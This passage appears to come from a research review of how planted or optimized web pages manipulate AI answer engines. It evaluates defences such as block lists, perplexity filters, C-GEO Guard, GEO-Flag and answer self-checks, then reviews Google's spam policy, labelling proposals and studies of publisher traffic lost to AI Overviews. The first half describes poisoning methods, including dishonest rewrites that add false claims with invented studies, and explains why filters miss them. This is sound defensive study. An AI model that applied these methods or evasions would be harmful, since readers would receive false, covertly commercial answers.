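### Excluding websites

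The bluntest defence is to ignore every site where ordinary users can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, one of the agents in their poisoning simulations. They ran the same 176 questions with and without a block on eight platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit. The block necessarily stops text planted on those platforms, so they tested how it affected the reports.

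Co-STORM did not search for replacements. The number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and its citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how much the sources differed in meaning fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and that neither measure fully captures the loss of informal, first-person accounts. This is plausible for a question about cancelling a Comcast contract, where another customer's experience may be the most useful source. But their argument is about what the scores leave out, and the measured decline was very small. They tested only one agent, and blocking might do more harm to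 one that retrieves fewer pages.

A bigger weakness is that a block list covers only the sites on it. This one would not have removed any of the pages that Guerra and colleagues published on their own websites.

### Screening retrieved text

A finer filter would work on individual pieces of text and keep the honest forum posts. Some earlier attacks on AI systems used computer-generated gibberish, so a common filter removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model would be unlikely to produce. Zhang and colleagues tried three measures of this kind on 300 extracts with planted text and 300 honest extracts of the same length. The extracts with planted text were more fluent, so the usual filter would discard honest posts and keep the planted material. Removing the more fluent text instead would not help much, because when the measures were used to compare one extract of each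 kind, they identified the one with planted text only 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An engine could instead ask a language model to judge each extract. Zhang and colleagues calculated that judging only the user-generated pages would increase the agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and that judging every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not report how accurate this method is.

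Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested filters on honest and dishonest versions of the same page in *Counter-GEO-Bench*. They took 247 questions from Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark, each with five web pages, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one of the five in two ways. The honest rewrite made the page clearer and more authoritative without changing any fact. The dishonest rewrite was optimized to the same degree but added a false claim. Three open models then answered the questions. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The attack's success rate is the average of these scores.

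Two of the defences, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3, are general safety filters that remove harmful passages. Nvidia's NeMo Self-Check examines the finished answer. Zheng and colleagues built the fourth, C-GEO Guard, for this particular problem.

| Defence | Attack success | Honest material blocked (original pages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | None |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.4% of passages |
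| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.7% of passages |
| NeMo Self-Check | 51.1% (two models) | 4.9% of answers with Qwen 3.5, 98.4% with Llama 4 Scout |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% of passages |

Both general filters removed fewer than 1% of the passages, even when one of the five pages was dishonest. They failed because a false claim, such as one about an antivirus program's detection rate, contains nothing violent, obscene or otherwise forbidden.

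Granite Guardian seemed to make results worse with Llama 4 Scout, since the outcome got worse for 74 questions and improved for 57. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. This could explain some of the changes, but not most. By their figures, Granite Guardian removed only about 17 of some 2,780 passages, so it altered the model's input for at most that many questions. The other changes must have a different cause, such as variation between runs, so differences of two or three points between filters mean little.

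C-GEO Guard's effect is far too large for that explanation. It converts each passage into a vector, e, and compares it with the average vectors, c_k, of eight kinds of dishonest rewriting. It removes the passage if

max over k of cos(e, c_k) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set on separate examples. They trained it on dishonest passages alongside honest rewrites of the same pages, so that it would learn what distinguishes the two rather than what distinguishes optimized text from ordinary text.

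The defence reduced the attack's success by 47.6% in relative terms. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest passages, or about 64 over 247 questions, so at most about a quarter of the questions lost one. This hardly affected the answers, presumably because other passages contained the same facts, and average accuracy with honest pages rose by 0.2 percentage points.

These results come from attacks that resemble the training examples. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting under the same instructions, the guard worked even better, cutting the attack success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%, but accuracy with honestly optimized pages fell from 86.8% to 82.6%. With a separately written set of attack instructions, the success rate fell only from 50.6% to 34.4%, a relative reduction of 32%. This last result is probably the best guide to how the guard would perform against unknown attackers, but it is still optimistic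 because nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the guard.

### Why style is weak evidence of falsehood

A web page can give a false detection rate in the same words as a true one, so no filter that reads only the page can distinguish them.

C-GEO Guard works as well as it does because it learned the patterns that accompanied false claims in the dishonest rewrites. Claude wrote these under instructions to support each false claim with material such as invented studies, endorsements and ratings. The guard might miss a false claim that lacks such support. Zheng and colleagues name checks against outside facts, measures of disagreement between sources, and records of where a page came from as possible additions.

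*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different task, detecting whether anybody has optimized a page at all. Its benchmark, GEOFlagBench, has 3,200 pages about health, finance, technology and travel. The 1,200 unoptimized pages include ones that people wrote before October 2022, the same pages after an AI model polished the grammar, and new articles that a model wrote from summaries of the original pages. The researchers made the other 2,000 by applying eight families of GEO methods.

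Several detectors had high F1 scores, a measure that combines the share of optimized pages a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.880, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored 0.876. But flagging every page would have scored 0.770, because most of the test pages were optimized. F1 also doesn't show which kinds of pages a detector wrongly flags. Pangram's published results imply that it flagged about 81% of the unoptimized AI-written pages but only 4% of the unoptimized pages of human origin, so it was largely detecting AI authorship rather than optimization.

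Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training a detector on pairs of pages. Writing z(x) for the detector's score for page x, they minimised

L = L_cls + α · max(0, m − z(x_g) + z(x_o)) + β · |z(x_p) − z(x_o)|

averaged over the training examples. L_cls is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, x_o is an original page, x_g is its optimized version and x_p is its polished version. The second term penalises the detector unless optimization raises the score by at least m. The third penalises it if mere polishing changes the score. F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944, and the share of unoptimized AI-written pages that the detector flagged fell to about 12%.

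They then applied the detector to 10,095 live pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of them, or 8.90%, with a slightly higher rate for Gemini (9.09%) than for Google Search (8.14%). That is an estimate of how common optimized pages are only if false alarms are rare. If p is the true share of optimized pages, then

flagged share = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

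where TPR is the share of optimized pages that the detector flags and FPR the share of unoptimized pages that it flags by mistake. The benchmark results imply a TPR of about 92%. With the FPR for pages of human origin, just under 1%, p comes to 8.9%. But if half of the unoptimized pages were AI-written, the FPR would be about 6%, and p would be only 3%.

The detector flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% of those from 2025 and 16.4% of those from 2026. Some of this rise could be false alarms caused by growth in AI-written pages. If the benchmark's error rates apply, though, false alarms can't explain all of the 2026 figure, because the detector would wrongly flag only about 12% of pages even if AI had written all of them. The trend is also tentative because only a fifth of the pages gave a modification date.

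Chu and colleagues also graded the links on the flagged pages and rated 69.3% of them hard to verify, mostly because the linked publishers had little editorial accountability. They did not grade links on unflagged pages, so this figure is not evidence that optimized pages have worse sources than others.

They say that a flag does not mean a page is false or harmful, and that the system is meant for analysis rather than automatic blocking. An engine that used the system as a filter would remove a page on which a clinic had rewritten its advice clearly, and keep a false forum post that nobody had optimized.

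### Checking the finished answer

An engine could also look for signs of manipulation in the answer itself, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that a poisoned report does not stand out. They compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80.

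The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is biased towards it, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Operators of a live engine would also have no clean report to compare with, because they would not know which pages to leave out.

NeMo Self-Check prompts the model to check whether the retrieved text supports its draft, and replaces an unsupported draft with a refusal. With Qwen, it blocked 12 answers when all the pages were honest and 8 when one was dishonest, so it did not help identify the attacks. With Llama 4 Scout, it reduced the attack's success to 0.4%, but only by blocking almost every answer, and accuracy with honest pages fell from 82.4% to 1.8%.

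Checking an answer against the retrieved text is a flawed defence against manipulation. The dishonest page is part of that text and fully supports the false claim, so a check that works correctly should let the claim through. Such checks address cases where the engine states something that none of its sources contain.

### Warning the reader

When an engine cannot determine whether a claim is false, it can still show readers how little evidence supports it. Engines already do this sometimes. About a quarter of the answers that used Guerra and colleagues' invented pages included some warning. Aral and colleagues recommend that engines highlight how confident they are in each statement and put a badge on claims that reputable sources dispute. They cite Spatharioti and colleagues' experiments as evidence that such signals reduce overreliance without slowing people down.

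Those experiments concerned an AI tool's ordinary mistakes. A planted page is a harder case, because the model may repeat its claim with full confidence, and in a data void no other source contradicts it. A plainer notice, saying that all the evidence comes from one website, might work better there. The engine could produce this notice by counting websites, without judging whether any of them is right, but a manipulator who publishes on several sites would avoid triggering it.

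### Google's spam policy

On May 15, 2026, Google extended the wording of its spam policy to cover AI answers. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition of spam covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into "ranking content highly". The new definition also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

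PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the change added no new rules. Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) reports that it followed a BBC investigation into how misleading pages influence AI answers, and that Google maintains it was already enforcing the rules. The policy prohibits hidden text, mass production of pages with little value, and false information about a business, among other things. Many of its definitions depend on the publisher's purpose. For example, publishing many pages is abuse if the main aim is to manipulate rankings, but a filter can't observe that aim or whether the publisher is lying.

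Planted posts also make it hard to decide whom to punish. Google counts spammy forum posts as a violation, but notes that site owners are often unaware of them. If it demotes a Reddit thread because of one planted comment, the honest contributors lose their readers, while the company behind the comment loses very little. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) uses Zhang and colleagues' results to argue that enforcement at the source is difficult.

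Google has since given hosts more responsibility for preventing spam. In October it expanded its advice on user-generated spam to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps, Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*. Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, takes this as a sign of where manual actions, the penalties that Google's human reviewers impose, are heading.

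A separate rule covers outside material that a website publishes mainly so that the material benefits from the site's established ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. GEO vendors do something similar when they buy space on sites that engines favour. But the rule exempts press-release services and sites designed for user-generated content. Google also does not apply the rule's penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area, where it may instead rank the outside material separately from the rest of the site.

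The first spam update after the May change ran from June 24 to 26. Google called it "a normal spam update" and said little else, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). Search Engine Journal explains that such updates improve the automated systems that detect spam. The update's only link to the new wording was therefore its timing, and Google did not present it as aimed at AI answers. Google's status dashboard (2026) records another update from August 18 to 21.

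*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes some indirect evidence of how Google treats self-promotion. Ray, a search consultant, ran 100 queries about business software and looked at "best of" lists on which a company had ranked itself first. In 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a list, the recommendation left the company out. Google may have discounted the self-praise, or the answers may simply have favoured better-known products. Ray advises companies that Google has penalised, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

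### Advertising law and the Chinese response

While Google's policy protects its search results, consumer law protects buyers and already covers hidden advertising. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules require paid advertisements to carry a clear label, such as "Ad" or "Sponsored", so that people can recognise them.

An answer engine can undermine this protection even if everyone else obeys the law, because it can repeat praise from a properly labelled review and leave out the label. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend FTC-style rules to the engines and to make clear that undisclosed commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing.

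China Media Project describes an official response in China consisting of warnings and CCTV's wristband broadcast. Such publicity corrects information about one product at a time and doesn't define what sellers may do.

### Proposals for labels on answers

Wen and colleagues propose that engines label an answer when its evidence has a material commercial connection. The label would depend on clear signals, such as links that track sales commissions or the "sponsored" markup that Google's policy accepts for paid links. Engines would show it only if such a signal appears in the text the model received or in a source cited for a key claim.

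One objection is that labels would often be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers rest on paid material, a detector that finds 80% of the paid cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would label 40 answers correctly and about 48 incorrectly. Readers might then distrust accurate answers or learn to ignore the label. Wen and colleagues accept this danger, so they insist on unambiguous signals. They would also word the label to make clear that a commercial tie does not imply an error, and test different versions on users first.

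This reply deals with false alarms but gives companies more reason to hide payment. A company that marks its paid reviews would get the label, while a competitor that conceals payment would get an answer that looks independent. Wen and colleagues recognise that hidden promotion already has this advantage, and they want platforms to demote undisclosed influence. Platforms would have to detect it first, and none of the filters tested so far checks for payment. Labels based on voluntary signals would probably work best if the law also punished concealment, using evidence that engines don't have access to, such as contracts and invoices.

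C-GEO Guard gives some support to those who argue that better filters will make such rules unnecessary, but it removed less than half of the attack's success. Wen and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of falsehood would not reveal who had paid for an accurate recommendation.

### Audits, claim-level links and source diversity

Outside audits would show whether any of these measures works. Wen and colleagues suggest that auditors put a fixed sample of questions to several engines every day for two weeks and weekly after that, recording which sources appear and how long they last. They estimate the cost at $50 to $300 through the companies' programming interfaces. Checking whether the answers are true would add to that. But such an interface can be a poor guide to the consumer product, as Jiang and colleagues found for ChatGPT, so an audit that relies on it could describe a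 product that few people use.

Wen and colleagues want companies to give auditors controlled access and to disclose in general terms how engines select sources. Aral and colleagues go further and call for regular, audited reports on how often AI answers appear, which kinds of site they cite, how often people click, and how many claims lack support. Both kinds of disclosure could be gamed. A developer could tune its engine to questions it knows auditors will ask, though auditors could reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret. A manipulator could use detailed selection rules as a guide, which is a reason to publish results in more detail than methods.

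Aral and colleagues also propose that each significant claim in an answer link to the exact passage behind it. This would make it much easier to catch an engine that misreports its source, as with the Google answer that reversed a study's findings on abortion. It would help less against planted text, because the passage on the planted page will match the answer. Links raise trust even when they are wrong, so a precise link to a false page could make the claim more convincing.

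They also advise readers to open at least two primary sources before making a decision about health, money, law or civic matters. This is sensible for an established subject, but if the subject is a newly invented shop, one company may have written both sources.

The most contentious proposal is diversity quotas, which would require engines to draw on a wider range of reliable sources. Aral and colleagues suggest a minimum number of varied links, visible without scrolling, for subjects such as public health and emergencies. A quota could help small publishers and make each frequently cited page less valuable to a manipulator. But manipulators could easily meet a quota that only counts websites, since even the vendor that Liu and colleagues paid $14 posted on five sites. A useful quota would have to count separate origins.

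The quota would also need somebody to decide which sources are reliable. If the engine's developer decides, the quota changes little, since the developer already chooses the sources. If a government decides, it gains influence over answers about its own conduct. An independent rating service such as Media Bias/Fact Check avoids both problems but covers too little of the web, so a quota limited to the sites it rates would exclude many of the small publishers the quota is supposed to help. Aral and colleagues suggest a fast appeal for cases in which engines neglect authoritative sources, but they do not say who would hear it or how a little-known site could prove it deserves a place.

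## Traffic to publishers: experiments, measurements and regulation

Studies of publishers' traffic measure the effect of AI answers, not of manipulated pages. An AI Overview can keep a reader on Google's page whether its sources are genuine or planted. Manipulation affects which sites get the smaller number of visits that remain and which appear in the answer's text.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

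The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment that Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a desktop Chrome extension. The extension recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. A control group of 396 people saw Google's usual results. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent every search by the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode.

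Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 among people whose extension hid it. Of these searches, 72% ended without such a click when the Overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. On the remaining searches, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times), so the difference on searches with an Overview can't come from one group being keener to click.

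The percentage depends on which number comes first. Relative to a page without an Overview, the loss is

(0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61 = 38%

That figure is from the April draft. PPC Land reports that the June revision has 0.37 clicks with the summaries and 0.62 without them, a fall of 39.8% when they are shown. Hiding the summaries raised clicks by 66%, a larger percentage because the rise is measured from the lower number.

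More than 80% of the Overviews appeared above all other results, and these account for almost the whole effect. Hiding them raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and clicks on the first ordinary result from 0.12 to 0.23. Hiding Overviews that would have appeared lower on the page made no difference. This may be because readers pay most attention to the top of the page, or because Google, which chooses the position, puts Overviews lower for questions on which people would click through anyway. The June revision also separates searches by purpose. The effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. It was indistinguishable from zero for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but those groups were much smaller.

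Ad clicks stayed at about 0.02 per search in both groups. Publishers therefore lost visits on searches where Google lost no measurable ad clicks, although a moderate change could go undetected at such a low rate.

The two groups, with and without Overviews, also gave Google equal ratings, about 4 out of 5 for both satisfaction and quality of information. Over 95% of people had noticed no change to their results or were unsure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert traffic without measurably improving the user's experience. The survey supports this, but it could have missed a real benefit. People answered it after two weeks, and Agarwal concedes in an interview for Seufert's podcast, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that they may have forgotten a small convenience. The survey also could not establish whether people found correct answers faster. In Spatharioti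 and colleagues' experiments, an AI search tool halved the time people needed.

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all searches. Their satisfaction was also more than a point lower on the five-point scale. Many removed the extension or installed another one to get ordinary results back, so the people who remained were probably those who disliked AI Mode least. Agarwal and Sen rightly treat these results as exploratory. People who choose AI Mode for some questions may behave differently from people who have to use it for all of them.

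The main result is harder to dismiss. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) lists the outcomes the researchers registered before the experiment as the ones they would measure. They planned for about 1,500 people and calculated that they needed only about 125 per group to detect a five-percentage-point change. After the two weeks, they swapped the conditions of the two main groups for people who kept the extension, and Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent.

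The experiment does not cover phones, and its participants were fairly active users who had agreed to let researchers track them. Its results reflect Google's page as it looked in early 2026. Sen suggests that people might learn to scroll past the Overviews, which would reduce the loss, or that Google might move closer to AI Mode, which would increase it.

### Comparisons without random assignment

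Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to a results page without an AI summary and in 8% of visits to a page with one, a rate 47% lower. According to PPC Land, Google dismissed the research for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

The objection has some basis. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two, and people who type long questions might click less even without a summary. Pew also reran each search in April to see whether it produced a summary, so it must have misclassified some.

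Agarwal and Sen's data can be used to check how misleading such a comparison is. Within their control group, people clicked 40% less on searches with an Overview than on searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a reduction of 38%. The mix of searches therefore made little difference in that sample, which lends support to Pew's result, though Pew studied different people in a different year.

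Comparisons over time are weaker evidence than the experiment. PPC Land reports that Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, examined searches with Overviews for 42 client organisations between June 2024 and September 2025. The click rate fell by 61% on ordinary results and by 68% on advertisements. Since the experiment found no effect on advertisements, something besides the Overviews probably contributed to Seer's figures. The SEO software company Ahrefs first estimated the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5%, then raised this to 58% in February 2026.

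A comparison over time is more informative if it includes something the change did not affect. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles. Google gave American users Overviews by default in May 2024 but did not start doing so in the European Union until early 2025. The study uses monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024, for about 500,000 English-German article pairs and 531,000 English-French pairs.

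English articles in the German comparison averaged 4,222 search visits a month before May and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones 89.2%, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.945. English Wikipedia therefore had about 5.5% fewer visits than if it had followed the German trend. Comparing only English traffic before and after the launch would have made the effect look nearly three times as large.

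The full model is, in simplified form,

log(expected visits) = a(article, language) + d(month) + b · (English, from May 2024)

where a absorbs how popular each article is in each language, d absorbs changes that affect both languages in a given month, and b is the extra change in English. The estimate against German is b = −0.0561. Since e^(−0.0561) = 0.9455, this is a fall of 5.45%. Against French, the fall is 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan convert the average into about 100 million lost visits a month.

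All this assumes that, without Overviews, English traffic would have followed the same trend as traffic in the other languages. The researchers found no significant shift when they tested March as a false launch date. But the result stays clearly below zero only if the languages' trends diverged after the launch by no more than 35% to 40% of the largest change seen before it, which is a narrow margin. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gave a fall of 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. Agarwal and Sen add that other events, such as faster adoption of chatbots among English readers, could have affected those readers differently at the same time.

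The direction of the effect is still informative, because earlier research on news aggregators mostly found the opposite. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which Spanish publishers lost visits after Google News became unavailable in Spain. A list of headlines and short extracts leads readers to the articles, whereas an Overview can answer their question directly. Wikipedia is among the sites that AI summaries cite most, but the citations did not make up for its losses.

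### What publishers recorded

Publishers have recorded much larger losses. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline, according to Chartbeat, an analytics company, whose figures are reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The similarity to the experiment's result is a coincidence, because the 40% covers all visits from Google Search, including those from searches without an Overview, and compares two dates when Overviews already existed.

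Search also supplies a smaller share of page views. In North America, the share fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later, Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. It fell in nine of the ten regions that Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%. Yet Chartbeat says total traffic across its network has held steady. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports growth in direct visits, visits from other pages of the same site, and "dark social" (links that people share privately). If total traffic in North America also held steady, traffic from sources other than search must have grown by about 11%.

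Losses vary widely between publishers. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports losses in search traffic of 22% for sites with more than 100,000 daily page views, 47% for medium-sized sites and 60% for those with fewer than about 10,000. Small sites are also less likely to have readers who come to them directly, so the same percentage loss would hurt them more. This is a poor sign for Aggarwal and colleagues' hope, based on their 2023 benchmark, that generative engines would help small creators compete.

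The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google search traffic fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but was only 21% lower than in May 2023. If traffic in May 2023 was 100, it was 79 in November 2025 and must have been about 118 in November 2024. Traffic was therefore higher six months after the American launch of Overviews than a year before it. News of the US presidential election may have raised traffic in November 2024, which would make the following year's fall look steeper.

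Individual companies' figures vary even more. Ziff Davis, a large American digital publisher, said its organic Google referrals had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Its revenue fell by only 2.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, though the company also wrote off $54.8 million on its health media business. At the magazine group People Inc., Google search fell from 54% to 24% of traffic, while digital advertising revenue fell by 3% in the third quarter of 2025 (Digiday, *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*). For large companies, at least in the short run, income evidently does not fall in proportion to visits from Google.

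DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence about the company's total traffic. The same article reports that 19 members of Digital Content Next, a trade association, lost between 1% and 25% of their Google traffic between May and June 2025. Companies choose which figures to publish, and those asking a regulator for help have reason to choose striking ones.

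### Why 5% and 40% can both be right

The studies divide the lost clicks by very different totals:

| Source | Visits or clicks covered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | All search visits to English Wikipedia, relative to German and French, May to December 2024 | −5.45% and −4.82% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Outside clicks on desktop searches that produced an Overview, early 2026 | −38% |
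| Pew Research Center | Share of results pages on which people clicked an ordinary result, March 2025 | −47% |
| Abu-Fadel, from Chartbeat | All Google Search referrals to publishers, July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, and the data include search engines other than Google, which has about 90% of the market. Google also showed Overviews for only some searches. If an Overview cost Wikipedia 38% of its clicks, as in the experiment, and x is the share of its American search visits that would have come from searches with an Overview, then the total fall is

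0.40 × 0.90 × x × 0.38

This equals 5.1% if x is a little over a third. Pew found summaries on only 18% of searches in March 2025, but on 60% of those that began with a question word. A third is therefore plausible for an encyclopedia, which attracts many factual questions. Google also extended Overviews to other countries during 2024, so some English readers outside the United States saw them. The large effect on an individual search is consistent with the small effect on Wikipedia's total, but this doesn't prove that both are accurate, since x is unknown.

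The experiment's own figure is also smaller when averaged over all searches. Overviews appeared in 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was 0.42 × 0.23, or about 0.10 clicks per search. Without Overviews, people would have made about 0.62 clicks per search, so clicks fell by roughly 16% overall.

The 40% fall reported by Chartbeat is harder to explain by Overviews alone. If Overviews spread from 18% of searches, Pew's figure for March 2025, to the experiment's 42%, with 0.38 clicks on a search that has an Overview and 0.63 on one that doesn't, clicks per 100 searches would fall from 58.5 to 52.5, or by 10%. Even if Google had put an Overview on every search, the fall would have been only 35%. This estimate is rough, because it combines two different samples and assumes that news sites lose as much as other websites, but it suggests that much of the decline has other causes. Possible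 causes include AI Mode, people asking chatbots instead of Google, changes in Google's ranking, and a shift towards forums and video.

### Google's objections

In August 2025, Google's head of search responded to reports of falling traffic by saying that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). Reid attributed the contrary reports to flawed methods, isolated examples and declines that began before the AI features were introduced.

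Some outside data was consistent with Reid's statement at the time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports that search supplied 19.0% of referrals to 565 British and American news sites in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. But Reid made the statement near the start of the year in which Chartbeat recorded a 40% fall, and Google did not publish the data behind the statement. The experiment avoids the problem of earlier declines entirely, because both groups searched during the same weeks. The Wikipedia comparison partly addresses it by measuring English traffic against traffic in other languages.

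Reid also argues that visits have shifted from some websites to forums, videos and first-hand reviews. This could explain how publishers lost visits while the total stayed stable, and neither Chartbeat's data nor the Wikipedia comparison can rule it out. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite one study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to Overviews. But the experiment counted clicks to all outside websites, so a visit that moved from a newspaper to Reddit would have left its total unchanged. Such shifts therefore cannot explain its result, at least for its participants.

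Google also defends Overviews by saying that people search more when they have them. According to MediaPost, it claimed an increase of more than 10% for the types of query that show Overviews, in markets such as the United States and India. Agarwal and Sen report no change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. Control users, who had Overviews, made about 98 searches in two weeks, 5 more than users without them, with a standard error of 8.6. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 12 fewer searches to 22 more, which includes a 10% increase.

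Even with 10% more searches, publishers would still lose 31% of their clicks from these searches, because each search would bring 0.38 clicks instead of 0.61. The number of searches would have to rise by about 61% to make up for the loss.

Google's remaining argument is that it sends slightly more "quality clicks" than before, which Reid defines as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid adds that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where somebody picks up a quick fact and leaves. If so, bounces should make up a smaller share of the remaining visits. For example, if 20 of every 61 clicks were bounces and an Overview removed all 20, along with three others, the bounce rate would fall from 33% to zero.

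PPC Land reports that the June revision found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. This directly tests Google's definition and contradicts the claim for these users. Sen accepts that Google may mean something else, such as purchases, which the extension could not observe. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing results from its own experiments, which Agarwal assumes it has run on millions of users.

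The effect on advertising is less disputed. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI Overviews*, Reid says that some queries may bring fewer advertising clicks but that advertising revenue is "relatively stable". The experiment found no change in advertising clicks, which is consistent with her account.

### What a citation is worth in visits

A publisher that loses visits to an Overview may get some back through the links inside it. Pew found that people clicked such a link on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, these links produced 7% to 8% of the outside clicks on searches with an Overview. Those searches averaged 0.37 outside clicks each, so the links received about 2.6 to 3 clicks per 100 Overviews. That is higher than Pew's figure, probably because the experiment's users clicked far more in general and Pew counted only the first three links.

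These clicks have to be shared among the cited pages. In simplified form,

visits per citation = (clicks on the Overview's links) ÷ (number of pages it links to)

When an Overview links to three pages, each citation brings on average between 3 and 10 visits for every 1,000 times Google shows it, and with six pages each would bring half as many. The first link may well get more than its share, but neither source reports clicks by position.

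By comparison, the first ordinary result received about 120 clicks per 1,000 searches with an Overview above it and 230 without one. A citation thus brings at most about a twelfth as many clicks as first place in the ordinary results. The page in first place loses about 110 clicks per 1,000 searches to the Overview, and being cited there recovers at most 10 of them. If clicks on the Overview's links are subtracted from the 0.37, the fall for ordinary results is about 45% rather than 40%.

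The sums are also small. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns $9 to $31 from display advertising per thousand page views. On that basis, a citation in an Overview that Google shows 100,000 times would earn the publisher roughly $3 to $30. A reader who subscribes is worth much more than one page view, so these figures understate what a publisher might gain from a loyal visitor.

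Outside Google, a citation currently brings even less traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from ChatGPT grew by more than 200% in 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views. PPC Land puts ChatGPT's share at 0.02% and Perplexity's at 0.002%. These figures exclude people who read a site's name in an answer and later type its address, because analytics software records such visits as direct.

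A citation can be valuable even if it brings no visits. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, suggests that a publisher could use its frequent appearance in answers as an argument in commercial negotiations, according to Abu-Fadel. A company that sells a product can benefit more directly, since a recommendation may lead to a purchase in a shop or on another website. The $14 order that Liu and colleagues placed would be a bad investment for anyone seeking advertising income from the resulting visits, but could be a good one for a seller whose product costs more than that.

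### Courts, regulators and payments

The evidence came too late for the most important American case, which was decided seven months before Agarwal and Sen posted their first draft. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, whose earlier ruling had found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search, refused to make the company offer publishers an opt-out from its AI products. No publisher had testified, and Mehta concluded that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it" (quoted in Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*).

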